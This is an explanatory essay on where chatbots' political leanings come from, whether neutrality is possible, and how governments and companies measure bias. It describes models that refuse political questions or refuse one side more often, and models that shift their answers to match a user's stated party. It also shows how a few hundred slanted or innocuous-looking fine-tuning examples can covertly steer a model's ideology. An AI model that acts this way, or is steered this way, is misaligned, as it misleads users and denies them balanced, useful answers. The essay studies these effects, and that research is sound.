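Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their makers' location: the Western models became less favourable to China, and most of the Chinese ones became more favourable. But if each model had been equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, its choices were almost evenly divided. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether Alibaba intended this preference or whether it was a side effect of training for something else.

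### How little training it takes

Experiments in which researchers choose the training examples give better evidence of cause and effect. In *PoliTune* (2024), training moved Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or right, depending on which answers the researchers marked as better in the training data. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that 100 politically slanted examples were enough to shift a model's leaning, even on topics the examples did not cover. The effect remained when slanted examples made up only 2 per cent of the training data.

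Training examples can shift a model's political leanings even when they do not look political. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 questions about economics. The answers were dry and factually defensible, and named no parties or politicians. One set favoured free markets and the other favoured left-wing economics. The resulting models also differed on subjects outside the training data, such as criminal justice and the environment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the free-market model moved an average of 0.186 to the right on these subjects, and the left-wing model moved an average of 0.168 to the left.

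Graham and colleagues also used 50 examples of workplace advice, of the kind a company might use to train an HR assistant. The answers tended to attribute employees' problems to the structure of the organisation and to take the affected employee's point of view. This advice moved the model 0.152 to the left, while economics answers meant to be balanced moved it slightly to the right.

Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the examples and then answers everything else as that person would. One odd result may only reflect word association. When asked about physical directions, the models trained on right-wing economics chose right, clockwise or starboard about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original model and about 41 per cent for the models trained on left-wing economics.

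The shifts were much smaller in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and on a standard set of opinion-survey questions. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, about half of the left-wing shift remained, but most of the right-wing one disappeared. Still, these experiments suggest how OLMo 3's post-training data could matter politically even though fewer than 3 per cent of its example replies had any leaning. The imbalance argument may therefore apply better to the small collections used in post-training than to the web as a whole.

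### Does training for truth push a model to the left?

Human ratings are another possible source. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences to predict what raters would choose. All three gave left-wing statements higher average scores than right-wing ones. The raters may not have intended this. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* suggests that they may follow the norms of the people around them or guess what their employers want.

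Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove preferences from the process by training reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, including facts from Wikipedia and school science. They removed the political content they found, which made up about 2 per cent of one collection and less than 1 per cent of the others. They tested the models on 13,855 pairs of opposing political statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the models gave the left-wing statements a higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

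In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) cites this result to argue that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left. An honest model accepts the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. A harmless model avoids insults and exclusion, which Hagendorff regards as a progressive concern. Developers also do not usually train models to value loyalty, authority or tradition. Hagendorff concludes that researchers who call the leaning a fault are arguing against honesty and harmlessness.

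The results by topic do not fit the part about honesty very well. The models trained on truth leaned left about three and a half times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, although no scientific consensus settles how powerful unions should be. The same models scored right-wing statements about taxation and the death penalty higher than left-wing ones.

The models may instead have learned an association during pretraining. If encyclopaedias, journals and other factual writing tend to have left-leaning authors, a model may treat a left-wing position as a sign of reliable text, much as the bird classifier treated water as a sign of a waterbird. This would fit the stronger leaning in larger models, which can learn subtler associations. Fulay and colleagues mention knowledge from pretraining as a possible cause but leave the question open. They also found that simple features of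 style, such as words like "not", could explain the result for one of the four collections but not for the other three. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-wing ones sound better, which could also explain the result.

A later experiment by Graham and colleagues counts against a general link between truthfulness and left-wing views. They trained GPT-4.1 on false claims about food safety, and it became more extreme in both directions, whereas such a link would predict a shift to the right. On a scale from 0 to 1, its extremism rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on questions meant to draw out hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.60 on questions meant to draw out hard-left ones. The model tended to support any claim that challenged mainstream opinion.

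*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) suggests a better way to study the relation between truth and politics. Political questionnaires show which positions a model endorses, but not whether its leaning distorts its answers to factual questions. Researchers could test this by asking the model factual questions, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment, and comparing its answers with published research. If the model made more mistakes in favour of one side, its leaning could not be justified as simply reporting the facts.

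Hagendorff's point about harmlessness is stronger, since a company that trains a model to avoid some harms and says nothing about tradition has made a moral choice. But the result is not inevitable. Conservatives also appeal to harm, as when they discuss victims of crime, and developers choose which harms to mention in their instructions to raters. A company can also train a model to present both sides, as Gemini mostly did in the Washington Post's test.

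### Grok's instructions

Written instructions are the easiest cause to observe, because a company can change them without retraining the model. In the summer of 2025, Elon Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In early July, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok gets updated to become a 'politically incorrect' chatbot* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user, citing the Heritage Foundation, that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

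The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions at different times. FlowingData (2025) reported that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* attributes most of these shifts to small changes in Grok's instructions, such as telling it to be "politically incorrect".

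The leftward movement shows how imprecise such instructions can be. They can also fail to override what a model learned in training. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China shrank by only about half.

xAI attributed one political behavior of Grok 4, released that July, to the model's own reasoning. When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and searched for what Musk or xAI had said (xAI, quoted in Willison, 2025). xAI then added an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from Musk's stated beliefs.

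### How to separate the causes

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers would need two base models that had learned from different text, and would have to give each of them the same two kinds of post-training. Suppose the four resulting models had these scores, with negative numbers on the left:

| | Post-training X | Post-training Y |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text A | −2.0 | −0.5 |
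| Pretraining text B | −1.8 | −0.3 |

Changing the post-training moves the score by 1.5 points, and changing the text moves it by only 0.2, so most of the difference between these models would come from post-training.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran an experiment of this kind on 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instructions, and repeated each training run three times to allow for chance. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained showed the same pattern.

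Social stereotypes also seem to come mainly from pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed them through more than 780 saved stages of training, using 25 mixtures of pretraining text. The biases appeared very early and changed little in post-training.

Political leanings may be different, because companies pay a lot of attention in post-training to how a model should discuss controversial subjects, and probably much less to whether it confuses survival rates with death rates. But researchers studying political leanings have mostly changed only the post-training of a fixed base model, without also varying the base model. Their studies show that post-training can create a leaning, but companies do not publish enough about their data and methods to determine how much of a commercial chatbot's leaning came from it.

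The most plausible account for now is that pretraining teaches a model both sides' positions and often gives it a weak left-wing default, which post-training then strengthens, reverses or hides. The imbalance of the web is part of the explanation, but it cannot explain Qwen's preference for China or how far Aldahoul and colleagues' models moved after pretraining.

### Leanings that nobody chose

Some leanings are deliberate. xAI wanted Grok to be less "woke", and *PoliTune* describes attempts to move models to the left or right. Developers can also aim for balance. Hagendorff quotes Meta's goal that Llama should be able to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue".

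Other leanings are accidental. Nobody decided that Dolma 3 should contain 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, and a company that trained a model on workplace advice would not expect the training to change the model's answers about the environment. An accidental leaning can also spread from one company's models to another's. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) suggests that many models may lean left because their developers trained them on answers written by ChatGPT.

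For many models, including Qwen, the public evidence does not show whether anyone intended the leaning. This weakens Vance's accusation that developers embed their progressive worldview in their models. The developers may well be progressive, but the results of post-training studies would be much the same if the leaning were a side effect. Vance named Musk as a possible exception, but one of the best-documented cases of a company deliberately changing a chatbot's politics involves him.

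Whether an unchosen leaning counts as an embedded value depends on the philosophical account. Van de Poel and Kroes require designers to intend the value, so Grok's shift to the right on economics could qualify, but its shift to the left on social issues could not. Klenk and Heyndels do not require intent. The left-wing default of many chatbots also counts under the rule that separated the HP camera from the bread knife, because it appears regularly in several kinds of test and the designers could have shifted it with a few hundred training examples.

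Intention matters more for deciding whom to blame and what to do. A company that produced a leaning by accident needs better tests, whereas one that wanted the leaning already knows about it and would need a reason to change its mind. This difference shrinks with time, as it did with the camera. Researchers have been publishing evidence of these leanings since at least 2023, so a company that measures one in a new model and releases it unchanged has decided to accept the leaning.

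## Could an AI system be made politically neutral?

A company that finds an unintended leaning in its chatbot can try to train it away, but must first decide how the chatbot should answer instead. Phillips-Brown argues that neutrality, the obvious goal, is impossible for search engines and most other programs that affect people's lives. But his argument concerns a very demanding kind of neutrality and leaves open whether a system could be neutral about politics.

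### Why relevance does not settle a ranking

Phillips-Brown defines a system as neutral only if no value outside its aim affects its results. A system's aim is what makes it the kind of system it is. A search engine's aim is to find relevant pages, so it is neutral only if nothing except relevance affects its rankings. Google also wants its search engine to earn money, but that goal is not part of what makes it a search engine.

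The trouble is that a page can be relevant in several ways. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in detail how hurricanes form and describes Hortense, an unremarkable storm. Another is short but covers Katrina, which most people have heard of. The first is more informative and the second more salient. Say the first page scores 9 out of 10 for informativeness and 3 for salience, and the second scores 4 and 8. If informativeness has a weight of *w* and salience has the remaining weight, the totals are

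first page: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

second page: 4*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 4*w*

The first page ranks higher if *w* is above 0.5, and the second if it is below. Phillips-Brown argues that the idea of relevance doesn't determine *w*, so the designers have to choose it for some other reason, such as keeping users coming back. A value other than relevance then affects the ranking. A similar underdetermination arises when a learning program's data fit several rules, but here the goal itself is incomplete.

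He thinks the argument also applies to AI systems that answer questions directly. A chatbot with room for three points about a proposed tax could choose the effects felt by the most people, the ones economists are surest about, or the ones politicians are arguing over. Other aims are incomplete in different ways. A program might aim to sort foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return home, but that aim does not determine whether "high" starts at 10 or 50 per cent.

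Some philosophers think every case like this has a correct weighting. If they are right, neutrality is possible in principle, but designers would still need a way to find that weighting.

### Could the user's purpose or a lottery decide?

One objection is that the user's purpose determines the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places. A search engine that knew which question a user meant could rank the pages accordingly.

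Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes settle the matter, but others do not. A child who is simply curious about hurricanes has no particular fact in mind, so her purpose favours neither page. Many political questions are like this. A voter who asks what she should know about immigration wants somebody else to decide what matters. It would help if a chatbot asked her whether she cares more about wages or refugees, but somebody would have to choose those options.

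Another objection is that the system could choose at random. Phillips-Brown replies with the example of a newspaper choosing among two Democratic and four Republican candidates, which cannot give all the candidates an equal chance and also give both parties an equal chance. The same problem arises for a search engine. Suppose that six newspapers have each interviewed a different one of these candidates, and that none of the six web pages is more relevant than another. A search engine that picks a page at random will put an interview with a Republican first two times out of three, while one that picks a party at random, and then one of that party's pages, will do so half of the time.

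Choosing between the two methods at random does not help either, because a Republican would then come first 7 times out of 12, which gives neither the parties nor the candidates equal chances. A lottery stops the search engine's operator from favouring a particular candidate on a particular day, but someone still has to decide what goes into the draw.

### Overriding an aim and supplementing it

Some pages are more relevant than others. For a search on the basketball player LeBron James, almost any page about him is more relevant than a philosopher's home page. An outside value *overrides* the aim if it puts the less relevant page first, and *supplements* it if it only decides between pages when neither is more relevant overall.

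The difference between overriding an aim and supplementing it is clearest in hiring. Suppose an employer wants a program to rank applicants by their qualifications, and also cares about helping disadvantaged groups. If the program ranks an applicant from such a group above a better-qualified one, that concern overrides the aim of ranking by qualifications. If it favors the applicant from such a group only when neither is better qualified, the concern supplements the aim. Someone might reasonably accept the second policy and reject the first.

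Phillips-Brown's argument shows that supplementing is unavoidable, but designers can avoid overriding. Google, for example, could have ranked its shopping service by relevance. A chatbot that leaves out a well-supported fact because that fact would help one party is overriding its aim, and its makers cannot excuse this by saying that perfect neutrality is impossible. It is pointless to complain that an outside value decided between two equally relevant facts, since some value had to, but people can still object to the particular value that was used.

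A search engine can also be right to override relevance, for example by refusing to show child abuse images to users who search for them. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people should ask which values affect the results and how.

### Neutral about everything, or only about politics?

Global neutrality excludes every outside value, including convenience and profit, while local neutrality excludes only one kind, such as political values. Phillips-Brown's impossibility proof applies only to global neutrality. A search engine's designers can decide how much weight to give salience without considering political parties, which makes the engine locally neutral about politics.

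Most people who want a neutral chatbot are asking for local neutrality, so the impossibility proof does not apply to their request. But local neutrality may not satisfy them. A small party whose pages rank low because few people have heard of it can still complain, even though no political value affected the ranking. Phillips-Brown suspects that every choice of weights gives some side an advantage.

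The developer of a language model can keep political opinions out of every decision and still produce a model that leans left, because the lean may come from the pretraining text or from examples that do not look political. Any rule about neutrality therefore has to specify whether it covers the developer's intentions, the model's answers or both.

### Ways of getting closer

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some viewpoints over others. They argue that this is unattainable for several reasons. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and taking no position helps whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human ratings carry biases. A language model's answers also vary, so even a model that is neutral on average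 will sometimes give a slanted answer.

These reasons are not equally strong. A commitment to tolerance prevents a model from being neutral between tolerant and intolerant people, but Democrats and Republicans who want fair treatment from a chatbot can both accept that commitment. The objection that moderate views are also a position applies to a model that always argues for the centre, but not to one that explains the main views and recommends none. The variation between answers is a practical problem that developers can reduce.

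Fisher and colleagues think developers should still pursue political neutrality. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques for approximating it. They judge each technique by whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves the user in control. The table lists the criteria that each one fails, based on their judgement rather than measurements.

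| Applies to | Technique | What the user gets | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | No answer | Usefulness, control |
| One answer | Avoidance | Related information that does not answer the question | Clarity, control |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| One answer | Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label | Safety, fairness |
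| One system | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | Control |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | A system that shares the user's leaning | Safety, fairness |
| One system | System transparency | A description of the system's leaning | Safety, fairness |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of systems with different leanings | Safety, clarity |

Refusal is easy to understand, but it can keep people from learning their rights, and a model that refuses one side more often than the other is biased. Avoiding a question can also imply an opinion. If someone asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model replies that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may take this as approval of the figure.

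Reasonable pluralism is closest to what people usually mean by a balanced answer. It gives users the most information, but the answers get long, and presenting a weak view beside a strong one can make the two look equally credible. Somebody also has to decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the term from John Rawls, who left it vague on purpose.

Uniform neutrality, which requires a system to treat all users equally, meets four of the five criteria, the most of any technique. The models whose answers moved to the right when the person asking claimed to be a Republican failed this requirement. A chatbot that gave everyone the same left-wing answer would meet it, so the technique guarantees equal treatment of users but not of viewpoints.

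Those shifting models came closer to reflective neutrality, in which each user gets a system that shares their politics. Companies already let users adjust their chatbots in milder ways. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and instructions that "don't change the facts". This is harder to guarantee with political questions, because a change of emphasis can mislead people without changing any fact.

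Diversity between systems would let each company have a point of view. Phillips-Brown similarly suggests that it might be fair for a search engine to favour its own products if it told users so and had about forty competitors. Fisher and colleagues measure diversity by the variance of the systems' answers, but variance is a poor test of balance. On a scale with negative numbers on the left, three systems at −3, −2 and −1 have the same variance as three at −1, 0 and 1, though the first three are all on the left.

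Developers can also combine techniques. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree in which the system gives a factual answer to a question such as "Where can I vote?" and treats disputed questions differently. Anyone can inspect the tree, but its designers have to decide in advance which questions are disputed.

### What the US government asks for

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump issued in July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, forbids models to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for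 them or can readily see them.

The exception for visible judgements resembles what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. A company can meet part of the requirement by publishing the instructions it gives its model, even if they are slanted.

One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers. In Phillips-Brown's terms, a concern for diversity overrode accuracy, and people of any politics could object to that. But DEI is the only ideology the order names. The order counts the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI, and these are partly claims about how people and institutions behave, so they can partly be tested against evidence.

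The budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Sellers have to supply at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency can ask for more, such as the model's standing instructions, the results of tests with pairs of political prompts, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. Vought set no pass mark for any test, so agencies mainly check whether a company can document what it did. The guidance expires after two years unless his office extends it.

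Agencies then had to write the principles into their contracts. The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) added them to the department's purchasing rules in May. In June the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, proposed a clause for its contracts. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the clause would have banned companies from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through their choice of training data, fine-tuning or instructions.

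NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban* reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, called the standard "infeasible" because language models work with probabilities and nobody can guarantee that every answer is accurate. The civil-liberties group EPIC (2026) and three allies called the principles ill-defined and asked the GSA to remove them. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, did not believe the companies were confused about what the contract meant, though he agreed that the government needed to work more on how to enforce it.

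The GSA conceded much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the ban on embedding ideological judgements and nearly every mention of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days if a change makes a model's answers noticeably more biased. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

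The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", along with anything else it chooses, and can suspend a model at any time. The companies' duty is now easier to meet, but they cannot know in advance what will count as ideological in the tests.

Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026 and called the company "woke". The dispute began when Anthropic asked the Pentagon not to use its systems for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The order was not a finding that the company's chatbot gave slanted answers.

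All these rules cover what the government buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a policy that would also cover chatbots offered to the public. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that companies could break the law on unfair or deceptive practices if their chatbots' answers reflect "ideological objectives". Under the proposal, these objectives include training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the judge of what is true.

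### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own tests, which, unlike the government's rules, measure neutrality numerically. The companies also had a commercial reason to publish them. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic presented its results as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model, GPT-5 thinking, then grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

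- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when several legitimate views exist and the user has not asked for just one;
- refusing to discuss a political question without good reason.

OpenAI's older models had worst-case bias scores of 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3), and GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 per cent. The models' answers were less objective on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so by its own measure the company can approach neutrality but has not shown what a fully neutral answer would look like.

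OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual answers showed political bias. That is a share of all answers, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 10 per cent of the political ones. Good scores for GPT-5 do not guarantee balance in later models either. When The Washington Post tested GPT-5.5 in 2026, most of the model's answers gave only left-leaning arguments.

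Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' approach to health care and another to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. It also recorded how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused.

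| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences between the first four models are too small to mean much. The conditions were also unequal, since Anthropic tested Grok, Llama and its own models with their standing instructions but GPT-5 and Gemini without any. These results and OpenAI's date from late 2025, and both companies have released newer models since.

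A Claude model graded the Claude models, which could have biased the results, so Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade some of the pairs. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. Their agreement does not prove that their grades are right, because both models may have the same political leaning.

Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Even-handedness, like relevance, has several dimensions, and the graders weighted them differently.

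A high score is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when nobody asks it to take a side. A model could write equally good speeches for both parties on request and still give only one party's arguments when someone asks an open question. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent, although American readers had judged Grok's answers to be among the most left-leaning that year.

### China's rule

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold the "core socialist values" rather than to be neutral. These twelve officially listed values include patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom and equality. The measures ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that damages the country's image. They also call for accuracy and forbid discrimination by sex, ethnicity or belief.

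Compliance with the Chinese rules is easier to measure than compliance with the American ones, because the Chinese authorities have set pass marks. In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a technical document that requires companies to test a model on a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions concern China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by having its model avoid politics altogether.

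This is an openly political standard of conformity, but a system held to it can still be neutral on other subjects. American readers rated answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as close to neutral on American disputes, in which the Chinese government has less at stake.

### Two questions for each standard

Good standards should treat questions of fact differently from questions of value. Scientists have very strong evidence that human activity caused most of the global warming since the mid-twentieth century. No evidence can settle whether the state should execute murderers even if doing so deters nobody, because the question already assumes the answer about deterrence. The table shows what each standard seems to require.

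| Standard | Did humans cause most of the warming? | Should the state execute murderers even if this deters nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| US order | Yes, with any real uncertainty | Neither side, unless the user asks for one |
| OpenAI | Yes, since one-sidedness is a fault only where several views are legitimate | Both sides, with no opinion from the model |
| Anthropic | Yes, since the evidence has produced a consensus | Both sides, and the best case for either on request |
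| China's measures | Yes, since accuracy and official values do not conflict here | Either side, if the answer does not attack the political system |

The standards can conflict in harder cases. If someone asks an American agency's chatbot whether employers have discriminated against Black applicants, truth-seeking seems to require it to mention the experiment with white-sounding and Black-sounding names on CVs. The order also condemns suppressing facts about race, so reporting the result should be safe. But if the chatbot called the result evidence of systemic racism, an official could treat the answer as ideological, because the order lists that concept as part of DEI. The October clause no longer refers to such a list, but it leaves the government to decide what counts as ideological content.

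Anthropic's written standard can also conflict with its test, because the standard requires factual accuracy while the test rewards answers with equally strong evidence on both sides. If the test paired a request for evidence that humans caused most of the warming with a request for evidence that they didn't, an honest model would give a strong answer to the first and a weak answer to the second, and could lose marks for it. Anthropic could avoid this by leaving settled questions out of the test, but its staff would then have to decide which questions are settled.

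In China, a factual question can be as sensitive as a question of value. Soldiers killed large numbers of protesters in Beijing in June 1989, but a chatbot that said so would risk breaking the ban on damaging the country's image. People also disagree about whether one party should rule permanently, which is a question of value, and the ban on opposing the socialist system leaves a chatbot little room to answer no.

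OpenAI's standard depends on the word "legitimate" and Anthropic's on "consensus". Both words serve the same purpose as Rawls's "reasonable". Most people could agree on how to apply them to global warming and the death penalty. Agreement is much harder on questions that mix facts and values, such as whether immigration lowers wages enough to justify limiting it. A good answer would report the evidence on wages, including its uncertainty, and then explain why people who accept that evidence still disagree about limits.

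### Is neutrality worth aiming for?

The moral case for political neutrality is that it respects people's right to make up their own minds. Fisher and colleagues add that reasonable people disagree and that nobody can be sure which view is best. They also cite experiments in which politically biased models influenced users' opinions and decisions. Such influence matters more from a chatbot than from a newspaper columnist, because readers know that a columnist has opinions, while a person who asks a chatbot for help with a letter may not expect any.

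There are also reasons against political neutrality. Many users prefer a model that agrees with them. Companies have a right to free speech, which may include building a chatbot with a point of view. Balance can also make an answer worse if the sources on one side are less reliable. These are good reasons to allow an openly conservative or socialist chatbot, but weaker reasons to allow a general-purpose one that has an undisclosed political leaning.

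The more serious objection is that calling a system "neutral" hides choices about what counts as bias. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* points out that Biden's order on AI warned of systems that reproduce existing inequities, whereas Trump regards the concern with equity as the ideology that needs removing. Retraining a chatbot to stop it from disparaging some groups would reduce bias by Biden's standard and might add it by Trump's. Each government could sincerely describe its own standard as the unbiased one.

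Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy for the Biden administration, told NOTUS that "there is no such thing as unbiased AI". He suspects that the American rules are vague so that the administration can use them against any company it chooses. That motive is speculation, but vague rules do allow such use, whatever the intent. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, raised a similar concern that what counts as truthful may depend on who is in power.

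This objection is stronger against a government that can suspend a contract after undisclosed tests than against a public test like Anthropic's, whose prompts and grading instructions anyone can download. A critic who thinks Anthropic's prompt pairs favour one side can write others and run the test again, but nobody outside the government can do that with an undisclosed test.

Phillips-Brown calls neutrality a "faulty shield" because a company that claims to be neutral has not yet defended any of the choices it made. The company could defend them by publishing which political questions it treats as settled and on what evidence. A user who thinks a question is not settled could then dispute that decision without first having to prove that the whole chatbot is biased.
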